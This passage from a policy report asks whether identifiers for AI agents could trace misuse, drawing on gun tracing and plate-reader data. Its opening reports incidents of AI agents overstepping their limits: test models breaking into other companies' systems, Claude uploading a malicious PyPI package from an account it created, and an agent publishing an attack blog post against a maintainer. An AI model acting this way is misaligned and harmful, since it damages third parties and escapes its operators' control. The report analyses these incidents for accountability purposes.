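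In one of these incidents, outsiders caught part of what the agent had done. Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry where programmers publish Python software, and PyPI's automatic security systems removed it after roughly an hour. The package was linked to an account, but Claude had opened that account itself with an email address from a free provider. PyPI could remove the package without knowing who was responsible, but anyone trying to trace it through the account would have found no real person's name there. An identifier that an agent can obtain without an identity check would have the same weakness.

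Anthropic's first search of its logs missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Staff found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. The evidence had been in the company's files for about seven months before anyone read it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

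It is less clear who first noticed the incident at Meta. According to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, the public heard of it through the news outlet The Information, which cited people familiar with the matter. Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had got into another company's systems. It blamed a setup error by Irregular, an outside company it uses for testing, in a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was still investigating at that point and promised a full account later.

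Google's case took longer to come out. Its Gemini model got into three companies' websites in May during a test conducted by Irregular, but the incidents became public only on September 18, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Google said it had informed the organizations, according to Free Press Journal's *Gemini Autonomously Hacked Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity Test* (2026), but that doesn't establish whether any of them had noticed first.

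Irregular was also Anthropic's partner in its incidents. If victims' logs had contained identifiers that named only the developer, they would have shown Anthropic, Meta and Google separately, but not what the cases had in common. To show that, an identifier would also have had to record who was running the test.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed on August 4. The institute had deliberately given Claude internet access for a test, and the model then took unauthorized actions online. The institute did not need to trace the agent because it knew which one it was running.

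### An agent whose operator nobody knew

Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library Matplotlib, had much less information to work with in February 2026. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun had proposed a small change to the library through the account crabby-rathbun on the code-sharing site GitHub. When Shambaugh rejected the change, the agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him.

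People could quickly tell that an AI agent had written the post, but the evidence did not show whose agent it was. Willison pointed out that the code was clearly AI-generated and that the account's profile had crab and shrimp emoji, a sign of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. Shambaugh had recognized the account as an agent before the post appeared.

In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh described examining the account's public activity using a method a reader had sent him. The account had been active for 59 hours without a long break, at regular intervals day and night, and had published the attack eight hours into that period. He took this as good evidence that the agent had been acting autonomously. He could not identify its owner from the activity, and he called the agent untraceable.

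He asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they wished. To prove ownership, the operator was to send him a unique key and then post the same key on one of the agent's accounts. This would show that the sender controlled the account without revealing their name. A signed request shows roughly the same thing.

The Decoder reported that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, six days after the attack. They published their statement on the agent's blog, so they evidently had access to it. They said they had set up the agent as a social experiment and had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand. They had switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh put the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote the post without direction or approval, 20 percent that the operator directed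 or approved it, and 5 percent that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are one person's estimates, and he was the target, but he had studied the evidence closely.

An identifier could have helped most in this case, because the victim noticed at once and wanted to know whom to contact, and the agent used its own accounts, not stolen ones. An ID from one of the model companies might have led to only part of the agent's activity, but the rejected code and the argument over it were on GitHub. If GitHub had required a verified person behind every agent's account, it could have passed on a complaint or, with proper authority, revealed that person's name.

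Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. That risk, and the chance that amateur detectives will identify the wrong person, is an argument for a formal way to request an operator's identity. He called for rules that would make agents identifiable and their owners traceable, and for platforms to be required to enforce them. A name would still not have shown whether the operator had ordered the attack. That would have required the operator's messages to the agent, and Shambaugh had only its public activity.

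### Which clues worked

| Case | What identified the agent or its source | How long it took | Who held the clue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Matching credentials, a hostname and a third-party account | 11 days from the start of the attack; 4 days from Hugging Face's disclosure | OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part |
| Espionage campaign using Claude, 2025 | Sustained suspicious activity on customer accounts | Ten days from detection to map the operation | Anthropic |
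| Anthropic's first three test incidents | Transcripts of test runs | Up to about three months | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's fourth test incident | Transcripts that the first search missed | About seven months | Anthropic |
| Meta's test incident | Unclear; Meta blamed its tester's setup error | Unclear | Unclear; Meta confirmed the incident |
| Google's test incidents | Unclear | Public about four months after the May test | Unclear; Google informed the victims |
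| UK AI Security Institute's test | The institute was running the agent | No trace needed | The institute |
| Attack on Shambaugh, February 2026 | For the agent, its profile and activity; for the operator, an anonymous admission | The agent, before the post appeared; the operator, six days later, with no verified name | The agent's clues were public; only the operator could supply the admission |

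In the cases where the identifying clue is known, the companies and the institute relied mainly on records of what their own agents or customers had done. Of the victims, Hugging Face contributed the most, because it had kept good logs and could recognize its stolen credentials, but it still needed someone at OpenAI to find the same credentials and call.

An identifier visible to victims would therefore be most useful where the victim has noticed the harm but the party running the agent hasn't, or won't come forward. Hugging Face and Shambaugh were both in that position. But a voluntary scheme would probably have failed in both cases, because the agents in the first were using other people's accounts and the operator in the second wanted to stay anonymous.

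The table also makes tracing look easier than it is. Most of the cases became public because a company searched its records and published what it found, or confirmed a news report. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can delete the logs, and no developer will find the incident in a later review. If the victim doesn't notice it either, it will go unreported.

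## How far does a gun trace get, and does it help investigators?

US police who trace a gun usually get a buyer's name. According to ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*, police asked ATF to trace 515,121 crime guns recovered in the United States in 2023, and its tracing center found a purchaser for 411,207 of them, or 79.8 percent. The rate was 74.7 percent in 2017. Each gun traced to a purchaser had a readable mark and a record that linked it to a person.

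These are shares of guns that police had and chose to trace. A shooting doesn't enter the count if nobody ever finds the gun.

ATF publishes other success rates, which differ because they cover different requests. ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026), a proposed rule on how long dealers must keep their records, gives 464,325 successful traces out of 614,995 in fiscal year 2024, or 75.5 percent. That total probably includes requests from abroad, where results are worse. *Foreword by ATF Director Dettelbach* reports that 36 percent of the crime guns Mexican authorities recovered in 2022 and 2023 were traced to a purchaser in the United States. Results also vary by state. From 2017 to 2021, the center found a purchaser for 85 percent of the guns from Wisconsin and 62 percent of those from California, according to USAFacts' *Here's how the government tracks guns used in crimes*. Guns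 without serial numbers may account for some of that gap.

### Is the buyer the person who had the gun?

For guns from 2022 and 2023, ATF compared the purchaser with the possessor, the person police connected with the gun when they recovered it. Where the center had found a purchaser, the two were the same person in 12.8 percent of cases and different people in 55.8 percent. In the remaining 31.4 percent, police knew of no possessor. The table applies those shares to every 1,000 guns police submitted, including those with no purchaser on record.

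| Result of the trace | Guns per 1,000 submitted |
| --- | --- |
| A purchaser, who also had the gun | 102 |
| A purchaser, but someone else had the gun | 444 |
| A purchaser, but no known possessor | 250 |
| No purchaser | 204 |

The top row is the product of two rates (0.796 × 0.128 ≈ 0.10), so roughly one gun in ten is traced directly to the person who had it.

That one-in-ten figure overstates what tracing reveals, because police usually had the possessor's name already. An officer who takes a pistol from a driver's waistband doesn't need ATF to find out who was carrying it. The trace may still help the case by showing when and where the driver bought the gun.

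It also understates the value of tracing, because a purchaser's name is most useful when police have no possessor, and the 250 guns without a known possessor can't count as matches. Some of their purchasers presumably had the guns until shortly before police found them. Where police did know the possessor, the purchaser was the same person in 18.7 percent of cases. If that share also held for the 250, traces would lead to the holders of another 47 guns, raising the total to about 15 percent. The true share could be lower, since a person may abandon a gun because a trace would lead to someone else, or higher, since a person who drops a gun while fleeing has no time to consider that.

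The 444 guns in the second row are harder to judge. Their purchasers may be able to say who got the gun next, such as a brother, a roommate or a man who paid them to buy it. But police have to find the purchasers, who may have forgotten or may lie. In 2023 women bought about 22 percent of the traced guns for which ATF knew the buyer's sex, while the great majority of possessors were men. So a fair number of guns must have passed from a woman to a man, though the figures don't show whether he received the gun as a gift, stole it or sent her to buy it.

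### Where the trail ends

Between 2000 and 2021, the tracing center set aside 1.74 million of 7.63 million trace requests early in the process, according to ATF. Half of those failed because the gun's markings or description were invalid or inadequate. Another 26 percent concerned guns from before the Gun Control Act of 1968. Most of the rest were duplicates, which aren't really failures, since somebody had already asked about the same gun.

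Faulty gun descriptions caused 14 percent of trace requests to fail in 2000 and 9 percent in 2021. ATF attributes part of the improvement to its training of police. Misreading should be a smaller problem with AI agents, because a server can log an identifier exactly as it arrives.

Some traces get past the maker but stop at a dealer who can't find the record of the sale. The rules then let dealers throw out records more than 20 years old, but this was a minor cause and stopped 0.26 percent of traces in fiscal 2021.

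Private resale is a bigger problem, and it isn't counted among the failures. If a woman buys a rifle from a shop and later sells it to a neighbor, the trace ends with her and ATF counts it as a success. In its proposed rule, ATF acknowledged that the older a gun is, the more likely it is to have been resold privately. About 53 percent of the successful traces in fiscal 2024 led to a sale less than five years old, and 11 percent led to one more than 20 years old. A buyer from 1998 may have moved or died, or may barely remember the gun.

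ATF has had some success tracing used guns that come back to a dealer. If Ann buys a new pistol and later sells it to a pawnbroker, who sells it to Bob, an ordinary trace runs from the maker to Ann and stops there, because ATF's tracing center has no record that the pawnbroker had the pistol. In 2000 ATF began sending letters to dealers that had sold at least 25 guns traced in a year, each recovered by police within three years of sale. These dealers had to report the serial numbers of the used guns they took in, but not customers' names. If Ann's pawnbroker was one of them, the center would find the pistol in his reports and ask him who bought it.

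By 2021 dealers had reported about 10.6 million used guns. Their reports had helped complete 190,598 traces, about one for every 56 guns reported and 2.5 percent of all trace requests in that period. *Comment on Proposed Rule on "Firearm Records Retention Periods"* (2026), by Everytown, a group that campaigns against gun violence, cites an internal email as showing that ATF suspended the program indefinitely in May 2025. Even while it was running, the program couldn't have led investigators to Bob if Ann had sold him the pistol herself.

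If a gun is stolen, the record still names the owner, who may be able to tell police when the gun disappeared and who had been in the house. But a straw purchaser can also claim a gun was stolen, and a trace alone can't show whether that is true.

Sometimes the last owner on record is a police department. Of the guns police recovered and traced between 2019 and 2023, ATF counted 25,414 that had once belonged to a government agency or been in police custody. Departments sell old service pistols, and ten states require police to sell guns they no longer need. Nobody would suspect the department of the later crime, but a private first buyer, who may be just as uninvolved, has to explain that to a detective.

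### Time to crime

A gun's "time to crime" is ATF's term for the time between its last known sale by a licensed business and its recovery by police. The name is a little misleading. If a man buys a pistol, robs a shop with it a month later and keeps it until police find it in his home five years after the purchase, its time to crime is five years, not one month. And if a dealer takes in a 30-year-old revolver and resells it, the time can be counted from the resale.

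The median was 4.2 years in 2017, fell to 2.1 years in 2021 and rose to 2.9 years in 2023. For 2022 and 2023 together, it was 2.3 years for pistols and 8.8 years for revolvers. Guns that police recovered in the state where a dealer sold them had a median of 2.1 years, compared with four years for guns that had crossed a state line.

Investigators look for short intervals between a gun's retail sale and its recovery because a person who buys guns for criminals has little reason to keep them. ATF treats anything under three years as a possible sign of trafficking. For a single gun this is a weak sign, since 49 percent of the traced guns from 2023 fell under three years. It is a stronger sign when the same buyer or dealer appears in repeated traces.

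The median can also fall without any change in how criminals get guns. ATF estimates that licensed dealers sold at least 12.4 million guns in 2019 and 20.5 million in 2020. With so many more new guns sold, police were bound to recover more of them, whether the owners had lost them, misused them or passed them on. Sales then dropped to 15.8 million in 2022, and the median rose again in 2023. Sales are unlikely to explain all of the movement, but they make the fall to 2.1 years weaker evidence of a surge in trafficking.

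ATF did allow for sales when it used the figures to ask whether criminals mostly steal their guns. A burglar takes whatever is in the house, so stolen guns should be about as old as guns in general. If theft were the main source, the ages of crime guns would follow past sales. They don't. Guns sold in 2022 made up 6.7 percent of dealers' estimated sales over the previous 20 years, but 22.0 percent of the guns of that age range that police recovered in 2023 and ATF traced to a purchaser. That is about 3.3 times the expected share. (ATF describes these guns as overrepresented by almost 328 percent, but 3.28 times the expected share is 228 percent more.)

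ATF concluded that buyers who diverted their guns, as straw purchasers do, were a prominent source. That is probably right, though the test can't distinguish a straw purchaser from someone who buys a gun and commits a crime with it. The test also assumes that burglars are equally likely to find old and new guns. If people keep a new pistol in the car and an old one in a locked cabinet, thieves will steal more new pistols.

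### Patterns across many traces

Traces can also reveal patterns, as they did in the Atlanta smuggling case. Robert Cekada, ATF's director, testified in 2026 that agents use trace data with other evidence to identify trafficking corridors. Dettelbach, his predecessor, described three, along the East Coast, around the Mississippi River and in the Southwest. Nationally, investigators linked about 6 percent of traced guns to at least one shooting, mainly by comparing cartridge cases. They linked 12 percent of traced guns from the East Coast route and 13 percent from the Mississippi River route. To find a route, investigators need only the places of sale and recovery for enough guns to show that the pattern isn't a coincidence.

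Another lead comes from the reports dealers file when they sell several guns at once. If a traced gun matches one of these reports, the center immediately gets the names of the buyer and the dealer. ATF completed 40,473 traces this way in 2021. The center normally deletes the buyers' names after two years unless a trace has connected the gun to a criminal investigation, so these reports help most with guns that reach criminals quickly.

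The number of traced guns from such sales doubled, from 19,307 in 2017 to 39,094 in 2023. Dettelbach concluded that a multiple sale had become twice as likely to include a crime gun, but the figures don't show that. The likelihood depends on the total number of multiple sales, which had also been growing for years, and police were tracing more guns of every kind. Among traced guns with a known purchaser, the share from multiple sales rose only from 7.7 to 9.5 percent.

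Counts of traces per dealer can mislead in the same way. Suppose one shop sells 10,000 guns a year, another sells 200, and police trace 30 recent sales to each. Both would have exceeded the 25-trace threshold for ATF's letters, but the big shop has 3 traces per 1,000 sales and the small one has 150. The small shop deserves a visit first, but its owner may be honest and just have a shop near a group of straw purchasers. An inspector would have to look at who bought the guns and whether the staff ignored obvious warnings.

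Traced guns aren't a random sample of crime guns, let alone of all guns. Some police departments request traces for nearly every gun they recover, while others do so only when they need to identify a buyer. Requests for guns recovered in the United States rose 52 percent between 2017 and 2023. Some of that rise may reflect more gun crime, and some may reflect greater police use of tracing. When a department starts tracing every gun, its city can suddenly look like a new trafficking destination.

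An AI company looking for abusive customers would have the advantage of knowing how many sessions each customer runs, so it could calculate complaints per 1,000 sessions instead of relying on raw counts. The sample would still be skewed, because complaints come from victims who notice something and bother to write. Agents that send clumsy spam would attract far more complaints than agents that quietly copy files.

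### Do traces solve cases?

ATF said in its October 2026 leaflet that roughly 75 percent of traces produce a lead that police can use to solve crimes. Nearly the same share of traces reached a purchaser in fiscal 2024, so "lead" most likely means a purchaser's name. That would include the buyer of a rifle from 1998 and a driver who was already under arrest. ATF also said that traces are critical in solving thousands of crimes a year, but the leaflet gives no totals for arrests or convictions. If "thousands" meant 5,000, that would be less than 1 percent of the roughly 600,000 requests the center handles each year. A low percentage wouldn't mean that tracing fails, because many requests concern possession cases with nothing left to solve.

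The leaflet's examples are better evidence that a trace can matter. The Highland Park trace identified a gunman whom a court later sentenced to life in prison. After a shooter killed six people at the Covenant School in Nashville in March 2023, traces identified the shops that had sold the guns, and agents and detectives went there the same morning. From the shops' security footage and interviews with staff, they concluded that the shooter had acted alone, so they could stop looking for accomplices.

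Four of the leaflet's five cases involved a mass shooting or an attempted assassination, where police have strong reason to pursue the name at once. A pistol found in a park may get much less attention.

In Highland Park, a trace gave police the gunman's name, though they might have found him by other means. Some critics therefore go too far in dismissing tracing. *The Illegal Gun Registry the ATF Keeps Stonwalling Congress Over* (2026), a column in the gun-rights outlet Bearing Arms, says that tracing "hasn't ever solved a crime."

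Supporters of tracing also overstate their case. Everytown argued that ATF's proposal to allow old dealer records to be discarded would make tens of thousands of gun crimes a year more likely to go unsolved. It counted each trace that would fail as a crime whose investigation needed the trace. In many of those cases, police already know who had the gun, and in others the old sale record would not have produced a lead. Everytown's more modest argument holds up better. Even after a gun has changed hands, police can start with the first buyer, but only if they have the record.

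At House hearings in 2026, critics of ATF focused on gun owners' privacy. The May 14 hearing dealt with limits on the release of trace data. The House Oversight Committee's *Higgins Opens Hearing on Privacy Protections and the Second Amendment* complains that ATF had repeatedly broken those limits. Rep. Summer Lee, a Democrat, disputed Republican claims about trace data and defended tracing as a tool against trafficking. The committee returned to ATF on November 18, and its summary, carried by Targeted News Service, has a headline about keeping record retention within the Second Amendment. The limits on releasing trace data also make it harder for outsiders to learn whether traces lead to arrests. ATF publishes totals, but researchers need the individual cases to find out what happened after each trace.

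Even with those cases, counting arrests in cases with successful traces wouldn't show whether tracing helps, because police often make the arrest before they request the trace. A better study would take guns with no known possessor and compare traces that reached a buyer with traces that failed for a reason unrelated to the crime, such as a flood that destroyed the dealer's records. If police made clearly more arrests in the first group, we could credit the difference to tracing. A deployer could run the same comparison for AI agents by checking how often complaints with a readable identifier led to a responsible person, and how often similar complaints did when a logging fault had lost the identifier.

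### An account holder as a first buyer

A deployer that checks a customer's identity when an account is opened creates something close to a gun dealer's record of a sale. The record is accurate at first, but the customer may later share the password, sell the account or have the login stolen, and the name on file stays the same. In a company, one employee may open an account that 200 colleagues use. Even if a registry linked 80 percent of harmful agents to a named person, investigators would still not know how many of those people had given the orders.

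A deployer can keep its records current more easily than a gun dealer can, because a hosted agent uses the deployer's servers every time it acts, while a dealer sees a pistol again only if someone brings it back. The deployer can notice when an account is used from a new country or paid for with a different card, and can ask the user to confirm their identity before the agent continues. It may also hold the user's instructions to the agent, whereas a dealer has no record of who later handled a gun or what they meant to do with it.

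An open-weight model running on someone's own computer is more like a gun after a private sale, because whoever released the model can't see who is using it.

The one-in-ten figure for guns may not carry over to agents, because police who trace a gun often already know who possessed it, while the owner of a website that an agent has abused almost never knows who was running the agent. Most agent cases would therefore resemble the 250 guns in every 1,000 with a purchaser but no known possessor. A name is most useful in those cases, but investigators have nothing to check it against. An investigator who treated the account holder as the culprit would sometimes accuse someone whose password had been stolen. It would be safer to first ask who else could have used the account, much as a detective asks a gun's first buyer where it went.

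## Do license plates and plate readers help solve crimes?

A license plate helps police only if somebody reads it. A pedestrian hit by a car at night has a few seconds to memorize six or seven characters as the car drives away. If a witness remembers the plate number, police can use it to find the registered keeper, but they still have to identify the driver. Sometimes they rely on the keeper's legal duty to say who was driving.

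### Hit-and-run crashes

The plate matters most when the driver has fled. In 2023 US drivers left the scene of 919,292 crashes reported to police, about 15 percent of the total, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Understanding the Increase in Fatal Hit-and-Run Crashes* (2026). Those crashes killed 2,872 people. The foundation had data only on the drivers police eventually caught, who made up 47 percent of those who fled fatal crashes between 2017 and 2023. Many of the others probably got away.

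About 78 percent of the deaths happened in the dark, when a plate is hard to read. Earlier research cited by the foundation found that police were more likely to identify a driver who had killed a pedestrian if the crash happened in daylight or the victim was a child. Better visibility may explain the daylight result, while the result for children more likely reflects how hard police and witnesses tried.

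Of the hit-and-run drivers police caught, 43.5 percent owned the vehicle. Another 39.5 percent were driving one that belonged to another private person, probably a relative or friend in most cases, and only 1.6 percent were driving a stolen one. For guns with both a known purchaser and a known possessor, the two were the same person in 18.7 percent of cases, so vehicle registration seems to identify the right person more than twice as often. The true share of owners among hit-and-run drivers could be higher, because owners may turn in people who borrowed their cars, making borrowers easier to catch. An owner who lent out a car last night can also usually say who took it, unlike many first buyers of guns.

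These figures cover drivers whom police found by any means, including tips and camera footage, so they don't measure how well plates work. They also cover only fatal crashes, which police investigate hardest. Chicago had about 37,000 hit-and-runs of all kinds in 2021 and 306 arrests, or 0.8 percent, according to NBC Chicago's *Chicago Saw 37K Hit-and-Runs in 2021, But Just 306 Arrests*. Minneapolis police made an arrest in 1,374 of 20,139 cases over five years, or about 7 percent, and in 10 percent of cases with injuries. According to the Star Tribune's *Minor Minneapolis hit-and-run cases rarely lead to arrest*, the arrest rate fell from at least 15 percent in 2017 to 0.7 percent in 2019, although police might still have solved some of the later cases.

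Cars in Minneapolis had the same plates in both years. Results differ just as much between cities. For serious and fatal hit-and-runs in 2021, New York police made arrests in 25.8 percent of cases and Chicago police in 2.3 percent, NBC Chicago reported. Chicago had already suspended 85.9 percent of its investigations. The rates may not be fully comparable, because cities use different criteria for reporting collisions (Los Angeles Police Department, 2013). But a tenfold gap suggests that arrests depend heavily on whether police follow up. In one Chicago case, an investigator found several homes and a business with cameras whose owners said police had never contacted them. By then the cameras had recorded over the footage.

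### Readers on patrol cars

A plate reader is a camera system that reads license plates automatically. In a typical patrol-car system, infrared cameras photograph each passing plate and software converts the picture to text. A computer compares the text with a "hot list" of wanted plates, mostly from stolen cars, and sounds an alarm if it finds a match. The officer is supposed to look at the plate before acting on the alarm. One car can read 8,000 to 10,000 plates in a shift. The system can also store the time and place of each reading, so detectives can later search for cars that were near a crime.

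Researchers ran two randomized trials of plate readers on patrol cars around 2010. *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots* (Lum, Hibdon and colleagues, 2011) reports on one of them, which covered 30 places in Alexandria and Fairfax County, Virginia, where car theft was common. Patrol cars with readers visited 15 of the places, chosen at random, and police carried on as usual in the other 15. The researchers found no difference between the two groups in car theft or other crime, either during the patrols or in the 30 days afterward. However, each place got only about ten visits, none longer than half an hour.

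The second trial took place in Mesa, Arizona, in 2008 and 2009. Taylor, Koper and Woods (2011), in *Combating Auto Theft in Arizona*, worked with a four-car police unit that specialized in car theft. In the first phase, which lasted 30 weeks, they randomly divided 117 stretches of road that car thieves were likely to use. The unit patrolled 45 with plate readers and 45 while typing plate numbers into a computer by hand, and 27 got only normal patrols. The unit spent about the same amount of time on both kinds of special patrol, with these results:

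| First phase in Mesa | With readers | By hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plates checked | 457,369 | 59,073 |
| Matches to stolen cars | 16 | 6 |
| Matches to stolen plates | 8 | 0 |
| Arrests for stolen cars or plates | 4 | 0 |
| Stolen cars recovered | 10 | 5 |

The readers clearly made the unit more productive, but it checked nearly eight times as many plates with them and got fewer than three times as many matches to stolen cars. Officers typing in plates got one match for about every 9,800 plates, while the readers got one for about every 28,600. The officers may have picked out cars that looked suspicious, whereas a camera reads every plate that passes, sometimes the same one several times.

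In a second phase, the unit patrolled larger zones, about a square mile each, for 18 weeks, again with a random choice of method. Over both phases, the readers led to 14 recovered cars and 5 arrests. That is about one recovery for every seven shifts' worth of reader patrols. When the unit chose its own locations based on recent theft reports and traffic patterns, it recovered a car in roughly two of every three shifts.

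The readers did not reduce car theft in either phase. In the first phase, theft fell briefly on the roads where officers checked plates by hand. Taylor and colleagues suspected that those officers were easier to notice, because they drove slowly around parking lots and side streets while the reader patrols mostly sat still. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's website for rating crime programs, calls plate readers "Ineffective" as a way to deter crime, based on the Virginia and Arizona trials. That rating covers prevention, not the extra recoveries and arrests in Mesa.

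Plate readers also can't identify a car as stolen until the owner has reported it. Taylor and colleagues estimated that police in Mesa heard about only a third of car thefts within three hours. By then a thief may have abandoned the car or put another car's plates on it.

### Fixed cameras

Most police departments that buy readers today mount them on poles, where they record every passing car day and night. This makes stored readings much more useful to detectives. *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019) studied a network of nearly 100 fixed readers in Charlotte, North Carolina, comparing how often and how quickly police closed cases of car theft, theft of car parts and robbery before and after the installation. Police solved more of the car thefts and robberies afterward, especially where there were many readers. But the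 improvement was no longer statistically significant once Koper and Lum accounted for other differences between the cases. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* points out that Charlotte was also running a real-time crime center and a large network of ordinary cameras.

The same difficulty affects a 2025 evaluation from Atlantic City, New Jersey, where police put readers on every road into and out of the city. Shootings, car thefts and property crime fell. Police also solved a larger share of shootings, though the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Reason Foundation notes that the city started another crime program in the same month, and the evaluation had no comparison city to help separate the effects of the two programs.

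In the largest study so far, Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, both criminologists and former police officers, compared 216 police agencies that installed fixed readers at different times with about 1,800 that had not. They described the results in City Journal in 2026. In the year after an agency switched on its first camera, car theft fell by about 11 percent relative to the comparison group. Other property crime did not fall nearly as much, which makes a general decline in crime an unlikely explanation.

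Clearances for car theft (cases that police closed with an arrest) rose by about 16 percent. US police cleared only 8.2 percent of car thefts by arrest in 2023, so a 16 percent rise from that rate would bring it to only about 9.5 percent. The increase began a few months before the cameras were running. Mourtgos and Adams explain that departments often buy cameras as part of a wider push against car theft, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the cameras.

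The same push might explain some of the fall in theft. Flock Safety supplied the installation dates for the research but did not pay for it. According to the company's summary, *Independent Study* (2026), theft fell most where it had been highest. If police departments there bought cameras when thefts were peaking, some of the decline would have happened anyway. The research is still the best evidence that fixed readers prevent some car theft, and it is stronger than the evidence that they help solve it.

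Mourtgos and Adams found no detectable increase in the share of stolen cars that police recovered, though recovered cars were found about six hours sooner. They point out that a camera helps recover a car only if the car passes a working camera, its plate is readable and already on the hot list, and an officer is free to respond. Like the four conditions for a trace, each of these can fail separately. *Measuring the Cost-Effectiveness of New Technologies in Policing* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2025) reviews many such studies and likewise concludes that results depend heavily on how a police department uses the readers.

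### Flock's share of solved crimes

Flock Safety, which sells fixed readers by subscription, makes much larger claims. In *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* (2024), the company estimated that police solve more than 700,000 crimes a year using its technology. It combined FBI crime data with a survey of its customers from April to June 2023. Two Flock employees wrote the study and two academics advised them, according to the trade publication IPVM. One of the advisers, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, later said he would have done things very differently had he known how Flock was working, according to Techdirt's *Studies Show Flock’s ALPRs Reduce Crime… So Long As Flock Controls*. Other academics told reporters that the study was not rigorous.

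A newer survey, in Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026), makes the 10 percent figure hard to believe. It estimates that Flock's products helped with 20 percent of the cases its police customers cleared in 2025. Flock also estimates that those customers handle a little over 40 percent of US crime. If they clear cases at about the same rate as other police, Flock helped with roughly 8 percent of cleared cases nationwide (0.20 × 0.40). Flock says most reported crimes go unsolved, so its products would have helped with less than about 4 percent of reported crimes. The 2024 claim also included businesses, neighborhoods and schools, but the gap is large, especially since Flock had fewer customers then.

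The 20 percent figure has problems too. Nearly 700 agencies answered the survey, but the figure relies on 307 that gave a percentage, and agencies that didn't keep count could estimate. Flock checked that the agencies resembled its other customers in population, but satisfied customers may still have been more likely to reply.

More importantly, police might have solved some of the cases that Flock "helped" with even without the cameras. A detective who already has a suspect's name may look up the suspect's car to confirm where it was, and the case then counts as assisted by Flock. In the same survey, 42 percent of agencies said Flock was involved in recovering at least half of their stolen cars. Yet Mourtgos and Adams found no detectable rise in the overall recovery rate. Both results can be true if the cameras mostly spot cars that somebody would have found anyway.

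Flock has also reported that one more plate reader per police officer is associated with a 9.1 percent increase in the clearance rate. This is a correlation, and adding one reader per officer in Mesa, which has about 800 officers, would take about 800 more cameras. The Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026) quotes Flock's claim and reports that Atlanta's clearance rates have not improved. Many of Atlanta's cameras don't read plates, and nobody knows what the rates would have been without the cameras, but an effect as large as the one Flock describes should be visible.

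### How a good reader produces mostly false alerts

Even if a plate reader makes very few mistakes, most of its alarms can be false, because almost none of the cars it scans are wanted. In Mesa, the readers found 24 stolen cars or plates in 457,369 readings, or about 52 per million. The example below uses a similar number of wanted plates, but all its figures are invented.

| Step | Invented number |
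| --- | --- |
| Plates read | 1,000,000 |
| Wanted plates among them | 50 |
| Wanted plates the system flags (90 percent) | 45 |
| Other plates it flags by mistake (1 in 10,000) | 100 |
| All alerts | 145 |
| Share of alerts that are wrong | 69 percent |

The system wrongly flags only one ordinary car in 10,000, but there are so many ordinary cars that false alerts outnumber correct ones by more than two to one. If 5,000 of the million plates were wanted, the same system would produce about 4,500 correct alerts and 100 false ones, so only about 2 percent of alerts would be wrong. An officer who gets an alert therefore needs to know how rare wanted cars are as well as how accurate the reader is.

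Looking at the plate before a stop helps a lot. If officers spotted 95 of the 100 false alerts this way, 5 of the remaining 50 alerts, or 10 percent, would be wrong. But the number of mistakes grows with the number of scans. Reason Foundation puts Flock's volume at about 20 billion scans a month. If police checked all of them against a hot list, the invented error rate would produce two million false alerts a month.

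Some false alerts come from bent or muddy plates, and others from two states issuing the same number. The list itself can also be wrong, or a car can carry a copied plate. A visual check won't catch either problem because the plate matches the list. Reason Foundation cites at least 31 documented cases in which police stopped innocent drivers because of plate reader errors. In one case of a misread plate, police held the driver at gunpoint. Only about a third of the cases resulted from camera errors. Most of the others involved human errors, such as an officer entering the wrong information or misunderstanding what the system reported. Nobody knows how many such stops go unrecorded, so these cases can't provide an error rate.

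Even a correct reading can lead police to the wrong person. In September 2025, a Flock camera in Bow Mar, Colorado, recorded a truck matching Chrisanna Elser's around the time someone stole a package there. She had driven through town. An officer issued her a summons on that evidence and declined to look at her dashcam and doorbell footage. The police dropped the case after she spent two weeks gathering evidence that she hadn't done it.

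### Automatic checks on AI agents

Plates became much more useful to police when cameras could read and store all of them, and websites could log agents' identifiers this way from the start. The stored record may matter more than an instant alert. Hugging Face noticed its intruders too late for a list of known bad agents to have helped, just as a police list of stolen cars doesn't help until the owner reports the theft.

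Servers won't misread an agent's identifier the way cameras misread license plates. But about two-thirds of the wrongful stops that Reason Foundation cites had other causes, and those would still affect agents. A website's staff might put the wrong identifier on a blocklist, or forget to remove a hijacked agent's identifier after the owner regains control. If websites share their blocklists, one mistake could lock an agent out of thousands of sites.

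An agent's identifier can also cover far more users than a plate does. Suppose a company has 50,000 customers and signs all their agents' requests with one key, and ten of those customers abuse a ticket seller's website. If the seller blocks the key, it also shuts out 49,990 customers who did nothing wrong. An identifier for each instance would let the seller block only the agents that caused trouble, though an abusive customer could then start a new instance and return.

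A police officer can look at a plate before stopping a car, but a server may refuse an agent in milliseconds with nobody checking. A mistaken refusal does little harm in a ticket sale, and the seller could offer a way to appeal. Freezing a company's payments or reporting an agent's principal to the police because of an automatic match would be much more serious. Before either step, a person should compare the logs with what the agent is accused of doing, because a valid identifier may show only that the agent visited the site, as the camera in Bow Mar showed only that a truck like Elser's had driven through town.

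## How much goes unmarked or unregistered?

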